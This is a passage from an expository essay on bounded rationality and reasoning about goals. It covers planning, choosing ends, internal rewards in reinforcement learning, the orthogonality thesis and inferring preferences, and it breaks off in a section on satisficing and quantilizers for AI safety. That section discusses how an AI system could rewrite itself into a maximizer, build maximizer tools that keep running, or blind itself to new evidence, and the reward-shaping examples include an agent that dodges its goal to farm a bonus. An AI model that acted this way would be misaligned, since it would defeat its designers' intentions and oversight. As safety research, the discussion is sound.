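Simon concluded *Reason in Human Affairs* by arguing that people should pursue goals tentative and flexible enough to suit their limited powers of choice. This goes further than calling reason a gun for hire, because it implies that some ways of holding goals are mistaken. On this view, a planner with a rigid blueprint for the next century is making a mistake, whatever the blueprint contains. But people can hold cruel goals as tentatively as generous ones. They can also keep an enormous final end, such as the good of everyone who will ever live, and adopt narrower working goals because that end is too large to guide daily decisions.

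### Plans that narrow later choices

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a more direct argument from human limits in the 1980s. Standard decision theory explains action by beliefs and desires, but he argued that creatures with little time to think also need partial plans, which they settle in advance and fill in later. A plan gives them problems to solve, such as how to get to Boston on Friday, and rules out options, such as a dinner in Chicago that evening.

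Treating earlier decisions as settled can save a lot of thinking. A holiday that requires ten decisions with three options each can take 59,049 different forms. Someone who settles the destination, then the dates, then the hotel, and doesn't reopen earlier decisions, has to consider only thirty options. They may miss the best holiday, but someone who reconsidered the destination while comparing hotels might never book one. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack outlined an artificial agent that works this way. A filter discards any option incompatible with the agent's existing plans, unless it seems important enough to reconsider.

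Plans change the form of an agent's ends. A person can want to be in Boston and Chicago on the same evening without being irrational, because desires often conflict, but can't rationally plan to be in both. A plan doesn't have to rank every outcome, though, and someone can plan to go to Boston without having a view about most of the alternatives.

Bratman didn't think that making a plan gives someone a new reason to carry it out. If it did, anyone could make a foolish act rational simply by deciding on it. To be consistent, a burglar who intends to rob a house on Friday must turn down dinner in Chicago that night, and must work out how to get past the alarm. Failing to do either would be a fault in the burglar's planning, but planning well does nothing to justify the burglary. So a limited agent's plans constrain which ends it can adopt next, but the constraint comes from the ends it has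 already adopted, whether good or bad.

### How Kate came to want to be a surgeon

Other philosophers argue that people can choose even their final ends rationally. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) disputes Bertrand Russell's remark that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". His main example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea what she wants to do with her life. After some thought she settles on surgery, and years later she is devoted to it for its own sake.

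Schmidtz calls Kate's early goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. If Kate had become a surgeon to gain prestige, she would lose her reason to operate as soon as she stopped caring about prestige. Her goal of settling on a career, by contrast, disappears once she has settled on one, but her devotion to surgery remains. She may still value having a career, but she no longer has to pursue one.

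An obvious objection is that if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery is only a means to having a career. Schmidtz replies that a person's reason for choosing an end can differ from the reason for pursuing it afterwards. For example, he may have cultivated his own love of writing partly because universities reward people who love to write, but it would be strange to infer that he must lose interest in writing when he retires. Whether people's reasons change this way is a question for psychology, and ordinary experience suggests that they often do.

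This shows that one final end can be a more rational choice than another. If Kate faints at the sight of blood, surgery would be a poor way to get a career she could settle into. But the standard she uses comes from other things she wants. Schmidtz says people find themselves with some ends, such as staying alive and being good at what they do. They need no reason to have these ends but would need one to reject them, so these unchosen ends give them a fairly stable basis for judging the ends they might choose. A teenager with different background wants could reason just as well and settle on fraud.

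### Making a vague end precise

Most ends are vague. The goal of being a good parent, for example, doesn't determine whether someone should accept a particular job. Richardson (1994) argues in *Specifying ends* that people can reason about an end by making it more specific, which doesn't require a prior goal of acquiring ends. He distinguishes this from deducing an action from a rule and from looking for a means. The narrower end keeps the original one and adds detail about how, when or for whom to pursue it. People can narrow their ends this way because they don't hold them as strict rules that cover every conceivable act.

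Simon's job applicant, left to choose between job B's short commute and job D's higher salary, could use this method. Suppose the applicant wants to be a good parent and, on reflection, decides that this means being home for supper on weekdays. Job D's hour-long commute is then unacceptable, so the applicant lowers the salary requirement and takes job B.

The applicant could instead have decided that being a good parent means paying for a good school, which favours job D. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson drew on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom to explain how to avoid an arbitrary choice. The applicant should pick the version that best fits all their other ends. If they think the local school is fine and already regret missing bedtimes, the supper version fits better. Richardson gives no formula for fit and doubts that anyone could usefully formalize practical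 reasoning as a separate logic.

In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book of the same name, Garver describes three obstacles to reasoning about ends that Richardson tries to remove. The first is the idea that people deliberate from their ends and so can't deliberate about them. Ordinary life suggests otherwise, since someone who wants to be a doctor may come to prefer law after learning more about medicine. The second, which Richardson finds in the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is the idea that a rational choice between conflicting ends needs a common measure of value. Richardson answers that people are often surer of concrete judgements than of general principles. A parent may be certain that missing a child's funeral for a meeting would be wrong, yet have no confidence in any theory of how to add up goods.

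The third obstacle is that justification has to stop somewhere, presumably at an ultimate end that nobody can justify. Richardson replies that no particular end has to be the stopping point. The person deliberating decides when to stop and can reopen any question later.

Garver finds these replies convincing but thinks Richardson treats the obstacles too much as philosophers' inventions. He argues that denying that people can reason about ends can serve a practical purpose. On his reading, John Stuart Mill and Sidgwick wanted to protect people from having to defend their way of life in public. Some people may also prefer to keep their deepest commitments away from argument, because an end that reasoning supports today could lose that support tomorrow. These are reasons to be careful about when to question ends, but they don't show that questioning them is impossible.

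### Does every revision serve a further end?

An instrumentalist can reply that each of these people revised one end for the sake of another. Kate wanted a career, and the job applicant wanted a life whose parts didn't conflict. Fehige's definition allows for this, because it lets reason favour one end over another when the choice affects how far people attain their ends. Schmidtz says he is working within a means-end conception of rationality, so much of his argument extends instrumentalism more than it refutes it.

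Instrumentalists can also say that people make mistakes about what they want. Fehige connects desire with how a person would feel about something if they imagined it fully and vividly while sober and undistracted. Limited agents rarely imagine things this way. The student who gives up medicine for law may always have wanted work that involved argument, and may have pictured a doctor's day wrongly. In that case, deliberation corrects the student's belief about their ends without changing the ends themselves.

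This explains the law student better than it explains an acquired taste. Someone might come to love whichever of two instruments they practised first. Before they start, imagining each life in full detail would leave them equally drawn to both, so they have no hidden preference for the cello to discover. A year of practising the cello would create one. Reasoning would not have picked the cello here either, since they could just as well have chosen by coin toss.

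An instrumentalist can explain any change of ends by naming a further end, such as "having ends that fit together", after the change has happened, just as an economist can make any satisficer look like a maximizer by picking the search cost afterwards. The claim that every revision serves some further end is therefore empty unless there is some way to tell in advance what would serve that end. Where a person's ends are vague and have no common measure, as the job applicant's are, there may be no fixed amount of satisfaction to maximize until the person has made them more precise. In that case, Richardson's account is a better description of what the person does than the claim that they are searching for means.

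Limited computing power plays only a small part in this answer. An agent with unlimited computing power would not need Bratman's filter and could predict its future tastes instead of guessing them. But it would still have to make any vague ends precise, and find a settled aim in life if it had none. The ideal agent never faces these tasks because it is defined as having a complete ranking from the start. The strongest arguments for reasoning about ends therefore challenge the ideal's assumptions about the form of an agent's preferences, and they would apply even if computing power were unlimited.

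They also leave decision theory's neutrality about the morality of ends largely intact. Schmidtz quotes the decision theorist Michael Resnik's remark that individual decision theory does not distinguish between the goals of a sadist and those of a missionary. Someone whose cruel ends fit together perfectly would pass every test of fit, and could make those ends more precise, plan for them and hold them tentatively. Friends might find a conflicting end to appeal to, such as the person's wish for company, but they might not. A philosopher who wants to call such a person irrational needs an argument that some ends bind every rational agent, as Kant thought morality did. That argument would also have to apply to agents with unlimited time.

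## Whether any goal can be given to a limited agent unchanged

The saboteur who took over the farmer's calculation only had to reverse the utilities, but a limited agent relies on shortcuts that suit some goals better than others. Limits on computation therefore threaten interchangeability of ends, the claim that the same reasoning machinery can serve any end, more than they threaten the other two kinds of neutrality. Experiments with simple artificial agents support this by showing that a limited agent sometimes achieves a goal best when it is pursuing a different one.

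### A bird that needs a different goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers normally use the reward to express what they want the agent to achieve. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked whether the two should be the same. They distinguish the designer's objective $R_E$, which scores the agent's behaviour from outside, from the internal goal $R_I$, which is the reward the agent itself pursues. The best internal goal is the one that leads to the highest score on the designer's objective:

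$$R_I^{*} = \arg\max_{R_I}\; E\big[\text{score on } R_E \;\big|\; \text{the agent pursues } R_I\big]$$

This is bounded optimality with the internal goal treated as one more part of the program.

The agent in the first experiment is a simulated bird in a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its end. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the objective gives 1 for each worm and 0 for everything else.

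The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and in this grid a worm can be eight steps away. If the worm is beyond its planning range, every action looks equally worthless and the bird moves at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore tried internal goals that add a bonus for doing something the bird has not done recently in the same situation:

$$R_I = \beta_E \times (1 \text{ if the bird has just eaten}) + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

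Here $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation. Repeating an action after one step earns no bonus, repeating it after two steps earns half of $\beta_c$, and repeating it after ten steps earns 90 per cent of $\beta_c$. With this bonus, a bird that can't find a worm when planning searches the grid systematically.

The researchers looked for the best pair of weights at each planning depth. The bonus makes no difference to a bird that doesn't plan, because such a bird behaves randomly whatever its goal. The bonus also doesn't help a bird that plans eight or more steps ahead. At depths in between, it helps a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

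In the second experiment, the bird can plan arbitrarily far ahead but can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It also has no record of which corridors it has checked since its last meal. The unbounded bird in the table keeps such a record and uses it to plan.

| Bird | Average reward per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the designer's objective | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
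| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Pursues the best internal goal found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | About 23,100 |

The bird whose only goal is to eat worms does far worse than one with no goal. This is probably because its first meal teaches it about one place where worms appear, and it keeps going back there. The next worm is always somewhere else, but the bird has no reason to look. The best internal goal gives eating a weight of 0.147 and the bonus for fresh actions a weight of 0.989, so a fresh action can be worth almost seven times as much as a meal.

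A third experiment gave the bird a faulty model of the world. Two squares in the middle of the grid form a dark room, and the bird can't tell which of them it is in. Its model assumes that its next location depends only on where it seems to be now. A bird with the designer's objective keeps entering the room and coming back out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. It earns 0.0138 per step. The best internal goal penalizes the bird for being in places where its model predicts badly. It also adds a small bonus for actions the bird has rarely tried, so that it builds a model in the first place. A bird with this goal takes the long way round and earns 0.0895, compared with 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids the dark room.

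The same internal goal also worked in another grid, where a fan blows the bird away from the worm. An agent with this goal scored 0.0782 there, close to the 0.0806 scored with the best goal found for that grid and well above the 0.0335 scored with the designer's objective. This suggests that an internal goal can suit a kind of limitation, such as a model that is wrong in places, rather than only a single environment.

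Sorg and colleagues designed these four tests themselves. They used a standard problem for the fifth, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Adding a reward for height helped at every level of detail in the representation of the arm's position except the coarsest. From many starting points, it helped more than changing the level of detail did.

These experiments show that a designer can't always install an objective unchanged, because the best internal goal depends on the agent's limits. But they don't restrict what the designer's objective can be. A designer who wanted the bird to starve could run the same search, score birds by how little they ate, and install the goal that scored best. Goals are therefore interchangeable in the search, though not in the bird, as long as the designer can simulate enough birds. In each experiment the search covered only two or three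 weights on features the researchers had chosen by hand, so better internal goals may exist.

One could also say that the bird still wants only worms and that its machinery has changed to give it a better way of exploring. Under either description, putting the designer's objective into the original machinery and changing nothing else does not work.

### Bonuses that backfire

Designers often add bonuses to an agent's reward to speed up learning, but a badly chosen bonus can do more harm than good. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) describe two opposite failures in *BAMDP Shaping*. An agent that earns a bonus for seeing things it failed to predict can end up watching a television that changes channels at random, while one that earns a bonus for predicting correctly can end up staring at a blank wall.

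They explain such failures by comparing the bonus with the real value of the agent's situation, which consists of the value of what the agent has learned and the value of where it is. Random channels keep surprising the agent but never help it earn more real reward. Seeing an empty part of a maze is less surprising, but it leaves the agent a smaller area to search. A bonus helps the agent when it rises and falls with these values and misleads it otherwise.

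In a standard test called Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth until it is fast enough to reach a flag on a hill. It loses 1 point per step, and each attempt ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues added a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley. This helped the car climb higher early in training, but the car later learned to avoid the flag to keep collecting the bonus. If the bonus averages $b$ points a step, an attempt that lasts $T$ steps scores $(b-1)T$, so the longest attempt scores best when $b$ is greater than 1.

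A safer kind of bonus pays for improvements in the agent's situation:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened to the agent up to time $t$, $\phi$ measures how promising its situation is, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 1, the bonuses in any sequence add up to the final value of $\phi$ minus the starting value, because the intermediate values cancel, so an agent can't profit by going round in circles. Lidayan and colleagues prove that bonuses of this form, and only these, are certain to leave the best learning method unchanged.

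They also prove that if $\phi$ has an upper limit and never falls during training, the bonus eventually has almost no effect on which behaviour is best. In one test, an agent faces 100 levers, only one of which pays. When $\phi$ is the number of different levers it has tried, the agent explores more and then settles on the paying lever. When it instead earns a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, it keeps switching between the paying lever and the others. In Mountain Car, they set $\phi$ to a smoothed record of the farthest the car had ever been from the valley floor, and the car learned to reach the flag sooner.

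These guarantees are most useful for agents that can eventually learn the best behaviour. The bird that can't see worms will never learn it, and Sorg and colleagues note that some limited agents do best if they keep exploring for ever. The bird's best internal goal is meant to change which behaviour earns the most reward. A bird with perfect eyesight and the same goal might tour the grid and leave worms uneaten, so a designer who improved the bird's eyesight should reconsider its goal too.

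### Any goal, but not in any machine

The orthogonality thesis is about all possible agents, so it is harder to refute with examples of particular machines. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, distinguishes a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that, for any kind of goal, there can be arbitrarily intelligent agents that pursue it. The strong form adds that the existence of such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

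Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could use the same reasoning, so its goal need not make it less intelligent. The argument doesn't cover goals that nobody could pursue even for money, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

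Neither form implies that every machine can pursue every goal. Yudkowsky mentions a theoretical agent, AIXI-tl, that can only pursue goals about its own sensory data, so it would be hard to give it a goal about the number of diamonds in the world. The thesis requires only that some agent could pursue such a goal. The bird is not a counterexample either, because a better bird could pursue worms directly.

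Yudkowsky argues that an agent that cares only about paperclips could still be good at science, because an intelligent agent will investigate whatever it expects to be useful, even if it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. This is true of an agent capable enough to foresee the benefits of exploring, but a more limited agent that can't foresee them does better with something like curiosity built in.

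A separate challenge comes from competition. The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open have an advantage. This claim is about which agents are likely to last, so it could be true even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible.

### The obliqueness thesis

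The orthogonality thesis is easiest to believe if an agent's beliefs and values are separate parts. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a web supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this division between prediction and steering. There is only one reality to predict, so minds that predict very well make similar predictions. Minds that are very good at steering the world may still steer it toward different outcomes.

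The 2024 obliqueness thesis denies that agents divide so neatly. It rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, that all final goals converge as intelligence increases. It holds that becoming more intelligent changes some of an agent's values but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones.

One argument against orthogonality starts from bounded rationality. No limited agent can do the calculations of expected utility theory in a complex world, which weakens the common defense that the theory works with any utility function. Less intelligent agents tend to have inconsistent beliefs and preferences. More intelligent agents have reason to make theirs consistent, because others can exploit inconsistent preferences for money. An agent's values therefore tend to change as it becomes more intelligent.

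This is a good argument about the form of ends, but it has little bearing on their content, since cruel preferences can become as consistent as kind ones. Gigerenzer also looked for people who had lost money through inconsistent preferences and found none, which raises doubts about how strong the pressure toward consistency is in practice.

### Trading beliefs against values

Another argument is that an agent's choices don't determine how to separate its beliefs from its values. The original farmer faces a 30 per cent chance of rain. A second farmer gives a wet week twice as much weight relative to a dry one but cares half as much about everything that happens in it, and so makes the same choices. The second farmer's probabilities for a dry and a wet week are 0.7/1.3 and 0.6/1.3, or about 54 and 46 per cent.

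| | First farmer | Second farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dry week | 70% | 54% |
| Chance of a wet week | 30% | 46% |
| Value of harvesting today (dry, wet) | 60, 60 | 60, 30 |
| Value of waiting (dry, wet) | 100, 10 | 100, 5 |
| Expected utility of harvesting today | 60 | 46.2 |
| Expected utility of waiting | 73 | 56.2 |

Both farmers wait. Each of the second farmer's expected utilities is the first farmer's divided by 1.3, and this would be true of any other option too, so the two always make the same choice. In general, if $k(s)$ is any positive number for each state $s$, an agent can change its probabilities and utilities to

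$$P'(s) = \frac{k(s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} k(s')\,P(s')}, \qquad U'(a,s) = \frac{U(a,s)}{k(s)}$$

and still rank all its actions in the same order.

New evidence doesn't separate the farmers either. If both see a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet week as before a dry one, both will now harvest. The first farmer's chance of a dry week falls to 54 per cent, so waiting is worth 58.5 and harvesting 60. The second farmer's chance falls to 37 per cent, so waiting is worth 40 and harvesting 41.1.

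The trade works only if the second farmer can value the same crop differently in different weather. An observer could rule this out by assuming that a crop is worth the same to a farmer in any weather. The observer would then wrongly conclude from the second farmer's choices that the farmer believes the chance of a dry week is 70 per cent.

Supporters of obliqueness argue that intelligence clearly restricts what an agent can believe, so if beliefs and values can be substituted for each other, intelligence probably restricts values too. They also point out that Yudkowsky's paperclip argument relies on such a substitution, because it replaces a strange desire with a strange belief about aliens who pay for paperclips.

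This is the weaker of the two arguments. The farmers' choices can't show which of them has which beliefs, but there may still be a fact about it, which talking to them or examining their brains might reveal. A defender of orthogonality can also say that values can vary freely, along with the beliefs that evidence never settles.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction provides a more detailed model of how limited agents change their minds. It uses a kind of betting market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Programs buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true, and a ticket's price is the method's current probability for that statement. A theorem prover gradually settles the bets, and more programs join the market over time. For example, a ticket on Lipman's 500-digit number being prime might cost 60 cents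 until the theorem prover reaches an answer. The method is much too slow to use, but in the long run its prices satisfy many of the rules that probabilities should.

Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms that the theorem prover uses. Their prices can settle at many different levels, as long as they are consistent with the other prices. These prices resemble values in that evidence doesn't determine them. But they also change as the market runs, and it is hard to know in advance which statements can't be proved or refuted. If an agent used the same market to estimate how much each outcome is worth, further thought would change its values as well as its beliefs, but wouldn't bring every such agent to the same values.

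This shows that a leading model of limited reasoning has no obvious boundary between beliefs and values, but other agents might have one. For example, a designer could keep the utility function in a fixed table and use the market only to predict outcomes.

Even a fixed table has to describe outcomes using some set of concepts, and a more intelligent agent may replace its concepts. An agent built to make paperclips would eventually have to decide whether a bent wire too small to hold paper counts as one. The original table might not settle this, so the answer would depend partly on how the agent reasoned. People face similar questions when physics or philosophy changes their idea of what a person is. Human brains also don't seem to contain a separate store of values that thought and language don't affect.

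Defenders of orthogonality can accept all of this. Two agents that both refine their concepts can still end up with very different goals, which is all the weak form requires. The strong form is harder to defend because it implies that no goal adds difficulty of its own, and goals that fit an agent's existing concepts may be easier to build in than goals that don't. Nobody has found a way to measure the size of this effect.

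### Goals an agent can hold but not achieve

A comment on the LessWrong forum post *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* objects more bluntly to orthogonality, arguing that some goals don't fit into a very simple model of the world. A thermostat can't aim at peace between two countries, because nothing inside it represents a country. The strong form of orthogonality partly allows for this by making an exception for the difficulty of the goal itself.

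A better defence of orthogonality is that having a goal is different from being able to achieve it. Someone can want peace between two countries without any idea how to bring it about. Limits on planning therefore don't prevent an agent from having a goal in the way that limits on what it can represent do. This weakens the argument from bounded rationality, because an agent may have a goal even if it can't calculate the best way to achieve it.

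This defence makes the claim much less informative. If goals need not affect what an agent achieves, it is easy to combine any goal with any level of ability. The bird with the designer's objective had eating worms as its only goal, but it ate fewer than two on average in 200,000 steps, so nobody watching it would have guessed that goal.

### Is she bad at choosing hotels, or does she like bad ones?

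Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent acts optimally or makes only random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn without knowing how the agent departs from optimal behaviour.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The result is a policy $\pi = p(R)$, a rule for what to do in every situation. They generously assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and only has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

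Thorstad's traveller rejected an excellent cheap hotel room that was a mile too far away and booked a barely acceptable one. Several explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A good room | By satisficing, with a strict limit on distance |
| Nothing in particular | By habit, whatever she wants |
| To make exactly this booking | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly this booking | By always doing what she wants least |
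| A bad room | By doing what a satisficer with the opposite wants would do |

An agent's behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal, even if an observer sees every choice the agent makes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner (the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy). The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its input will produce the same policy for any reward function.

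Some uncertainty about goals is harmless or easy to remove. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and if two goals lead to the same actions in one environment, an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in others. But watching the traveller in more places doesn't reveal her goal, because the explanations in the table fit whatever she does there.

The mistake can also do serious harm. Suppose a helper has to press one of two buttons for someone, and each button could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to that person, so pressing the wrong one could lose 2 points. A helper who knows nothing about what the person wants can do no better than toss a coin, which risks an expected loss of 1, half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general theorem to show that a helper who can't rule out any goal always risks at least half of the worst possible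 loss.

The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. The three middle rows of the table do very well by this measure. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these rows contain little else. The last row is about as simple as the first, because one can get from one to the other by reversing two signs:

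$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi, \qquad \text{where } (-p)(R) \text{ means } p(-R)$$

A preference for simplicity therefore can't tell a person's goals from their exact opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones in the middle rows, because it has to include precise facts about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is irrational also vary between cultures, and a person can change their mind about them. Their claim is a conjecture supported by examples. All the results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

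In science, this kind of ambiguity often doesn't matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, points out that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction. But someone who wants to help the traveller needs to know whether to look for good hotels or bad ones.

People do manage to understand one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they don't get these from observation alone. Resource rationality might supply some of these assumptions by treating many biases as good uses of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and would wrongly assume that people's goals are roughly the same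 as what evolution selected for.

### What inference methods take for granted

Every practical method adds assumptions of this sort. A common one is that people choose better options more often, with probabilities that rise exponentially with value. This works well for random slips but badly for habitual mistakes. If the traveller makes the same mistake on every trip, a researcher using this method will conclude that she likes the hotels she ends up in.

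Some methods fix part of the goal in advance. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one condition that allows an observer to identify the reward function exactly is knowing some policy with an expected reward of zero in every situation. For example, an observer who could assume that staying at home is always worth nothing to the traveller could measure other rewards relative to that. Other methods restrict the range of possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which concerns robots that learn from a few demonstrations, notes that methods based on limited planners typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. Its own method allows more complex goals, expressed as computer programs, but still includes a model of how a limited planner behaves.

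Wrong assumptions about what people know can cause errors in the inferred goal. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a driver who has never heard of a new bypass will appear to prefer the old road through town. Beliefs are also hard to infer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's behaviour as only partial evidence of its model of the world.

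A different approach is to take the goal as known and infer the limits. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people with imperfect memories in a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, and the person has to go to whichever end of the maze has the same object. At each step, the person has a certain chance of forgetting any sighting of the object. Those with perfect memories look once and go straight to the correct end. With a 40 per cent chance of forgetting, they look several times before leaving, and with a 70 per cent chance they sometimes go back to check.

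The method usually identified the chance of forgetting almost exactly from fewer than 100 steps of behaviour, with an average error of about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was sometimes slow to tell a chance of 0.4 from one of 0.6, because different memory limits can lead to similar actions. An artificial assistant could then adapt its help. It mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones which way to go.

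These results depend on knowing a lot in advance. Zhu and colleagues gave the method the layout of the maze, the reward for finishing and the way memories fade, so only the rate of forgetting was unknown. The simulated people with no memory show why the method had to be given the reward. They don't look at the object, since they would forget it immediately, and they pick an end at random. An observer who didn't know their goal could easily conclude that they didn't care which end they reached.

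## Whether a satisficing AI is safer when its objective is wrong

Nobody can reliably infer people's goals from their behaviour, so designers will sometimes give a machine an objective that leaves out something people care about. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) treat this as one of two main obstacles to safe AI, and ask how to build systems that avoid harm even when the objective doesn't quite match the designers' intentions.

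The number of paperclips a factory makes is normally a fair guide to its value to its owner, but the plan that makes the most paperclips might use up everything else the owner has. Some researchers hope that a machine that stops once it has made enough would never choose such a plan.

### Two places to put a threshold

Suppose that a machine makes paperclips and nine are enough. The designer can use nine as a stopping rule, so that the machine accepts the first plan it finds with an expected output of at least nine. Or the designer can write the threshold into the utility function, so that an outcome with nine or more paperclips scores 1 and any other scores 0. The expected utility of a plan that makes $N$ paperclips is then

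$$E[U] = 1 \times P(N \ge 9) + 0 \times P(N < 9) = P(N \ge 9)$$

and a machine that maximizes it maximizes its chance of reaching nine. The two designs lead to different choices among these plans:

| Plan | Expected number of paperclips | Chance of at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| Make ten, with a 90% chance of success | 9 | 90% |
| Make ten, then guard and recount them for a year | 9.99 | 99.9% |
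| Take a one-in-a-million chance of ten million | 10 | 0.0001% |

A machine with the stopping rule could accept any of the three, depending on which it finds first. A machine with the threshold in its objective always chooses the year of guarding. It would add a second year if that raised the chance to 99.99 per cent, because some doubt about theft or a miscount always remains. It has no reason to gamble on making millions of paperclips, but it may put any amount of effort into making sure it has nine.

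*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) expresses Simon's aspiration level as a 0-or-1 function of this kind. Simon's agent stops once it finds an acceptable option, whereas an agent that maximizes the expected value of such a function is still a maximizer. *Utility-Probability Duality* explains how someone delegating a choice can set a target so that an agent maximizing its chance of meeting the target also maximizes that person's expected utility.

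### Armstrong's argument that satisficers don't last

A stopping rule has a different weakness, which Stuart Armstrong described six years before his paper with Mindermann. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. If it turned itself into a maximizer of the same utility function $U$, it could expect at least as much utility as before:

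$$E[U \mid \text{a maximizer is in charge}] \ \ge\ E[U \mid \text{a satisficer is in charge}]$$

A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could therefore have a maximizer carry it out instead. For a machine that already improves its own code, rewriting itself as a maximizer may be simpler. Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents penalize the satisficer for becoming a maximizer.

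A reader of the post gave a case where a satisficer can meet its target in expectation only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so as a satisficer she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

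Sally's problem arises because she satisfices at each step. If she chose a whole strategy at the start, she could decide to refuse the nine without rewriting anything, but she would then act as a maximizer does. With a target of 8.5, changing and not changing would both pass, so her rule would give her no reason to prefer either.

The argument therefore shows that becoming a maximizer is usually acceptable to a satisficer, but necessary only in some cases. Armstrong's conclusion that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers also depends on how satisficers search for plans. A machine that examines familiar, modest plans first may stop long before it considers rewriting itself, but its safety then depends on the search order. The machine could also build a separate maximizer as a tool, and the tool might keep running after the machine had met its own target.

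Other readers tried to repair the design. One idea was to require that expected utility stay above the threshold in future, but the machine could ensure this by blinding itself once satisfied, since no new evidence could then lower its estimate. Another was to give the machine many aspiration levels, like those of Simon's job applicant, because maximizing one quantity usually ruins another. Someone replied that the levels can be combined into a single score, such as the smallest surplus over any of them, which a satisficer could hand to a maximizer. The reader who had proposed many levels answered that a plan that meets hundreds of them is less likely to neglect something people care about. This is plausible, but the protection then comes from the breadth of the objective rather than from satisficing.

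### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how far a machine can depart from ordinary behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, announced it in *New paper* (2015) as a way to formalize satisficing. The designer chooses a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The machine ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and draws one action at random from that fraction. If $\gamma$ models a person and $q = 0.1$, the machine acts as that person would in the best tenth of cases, as judged by the objective.

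Discarding nine-tenths of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most ten. In general,

$$P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{quantilizer}) \ \le\ \frac{P(\text{disaster} \mid \gamma)}{q}$$

If the base would cause a disaster once in 10,000 choices, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes one at most once in 1,000. It reaches that rate only if the objective ranks every disastrous action in the top tenth. The designer needs to know only that the base rarely takes disastrous actions, not which actions those are.

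This also answers part of Armstrong's argument. If people almost never hand control to a maximizer, a quantilizer will almost never do it either, even though it may be an excellent way to reach a threshold.

A smaller $q$ improves the score on the stated objective and weakens the guarantee. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, adds the two together. Suppose that the base's actions score evenly from 0 to 100, and that a disaster, which the objective overlooks, costs 5,000 points:

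| Fraction kept ($q$) | Average score | Highest possible chance of disaster | Guaranteed value after disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
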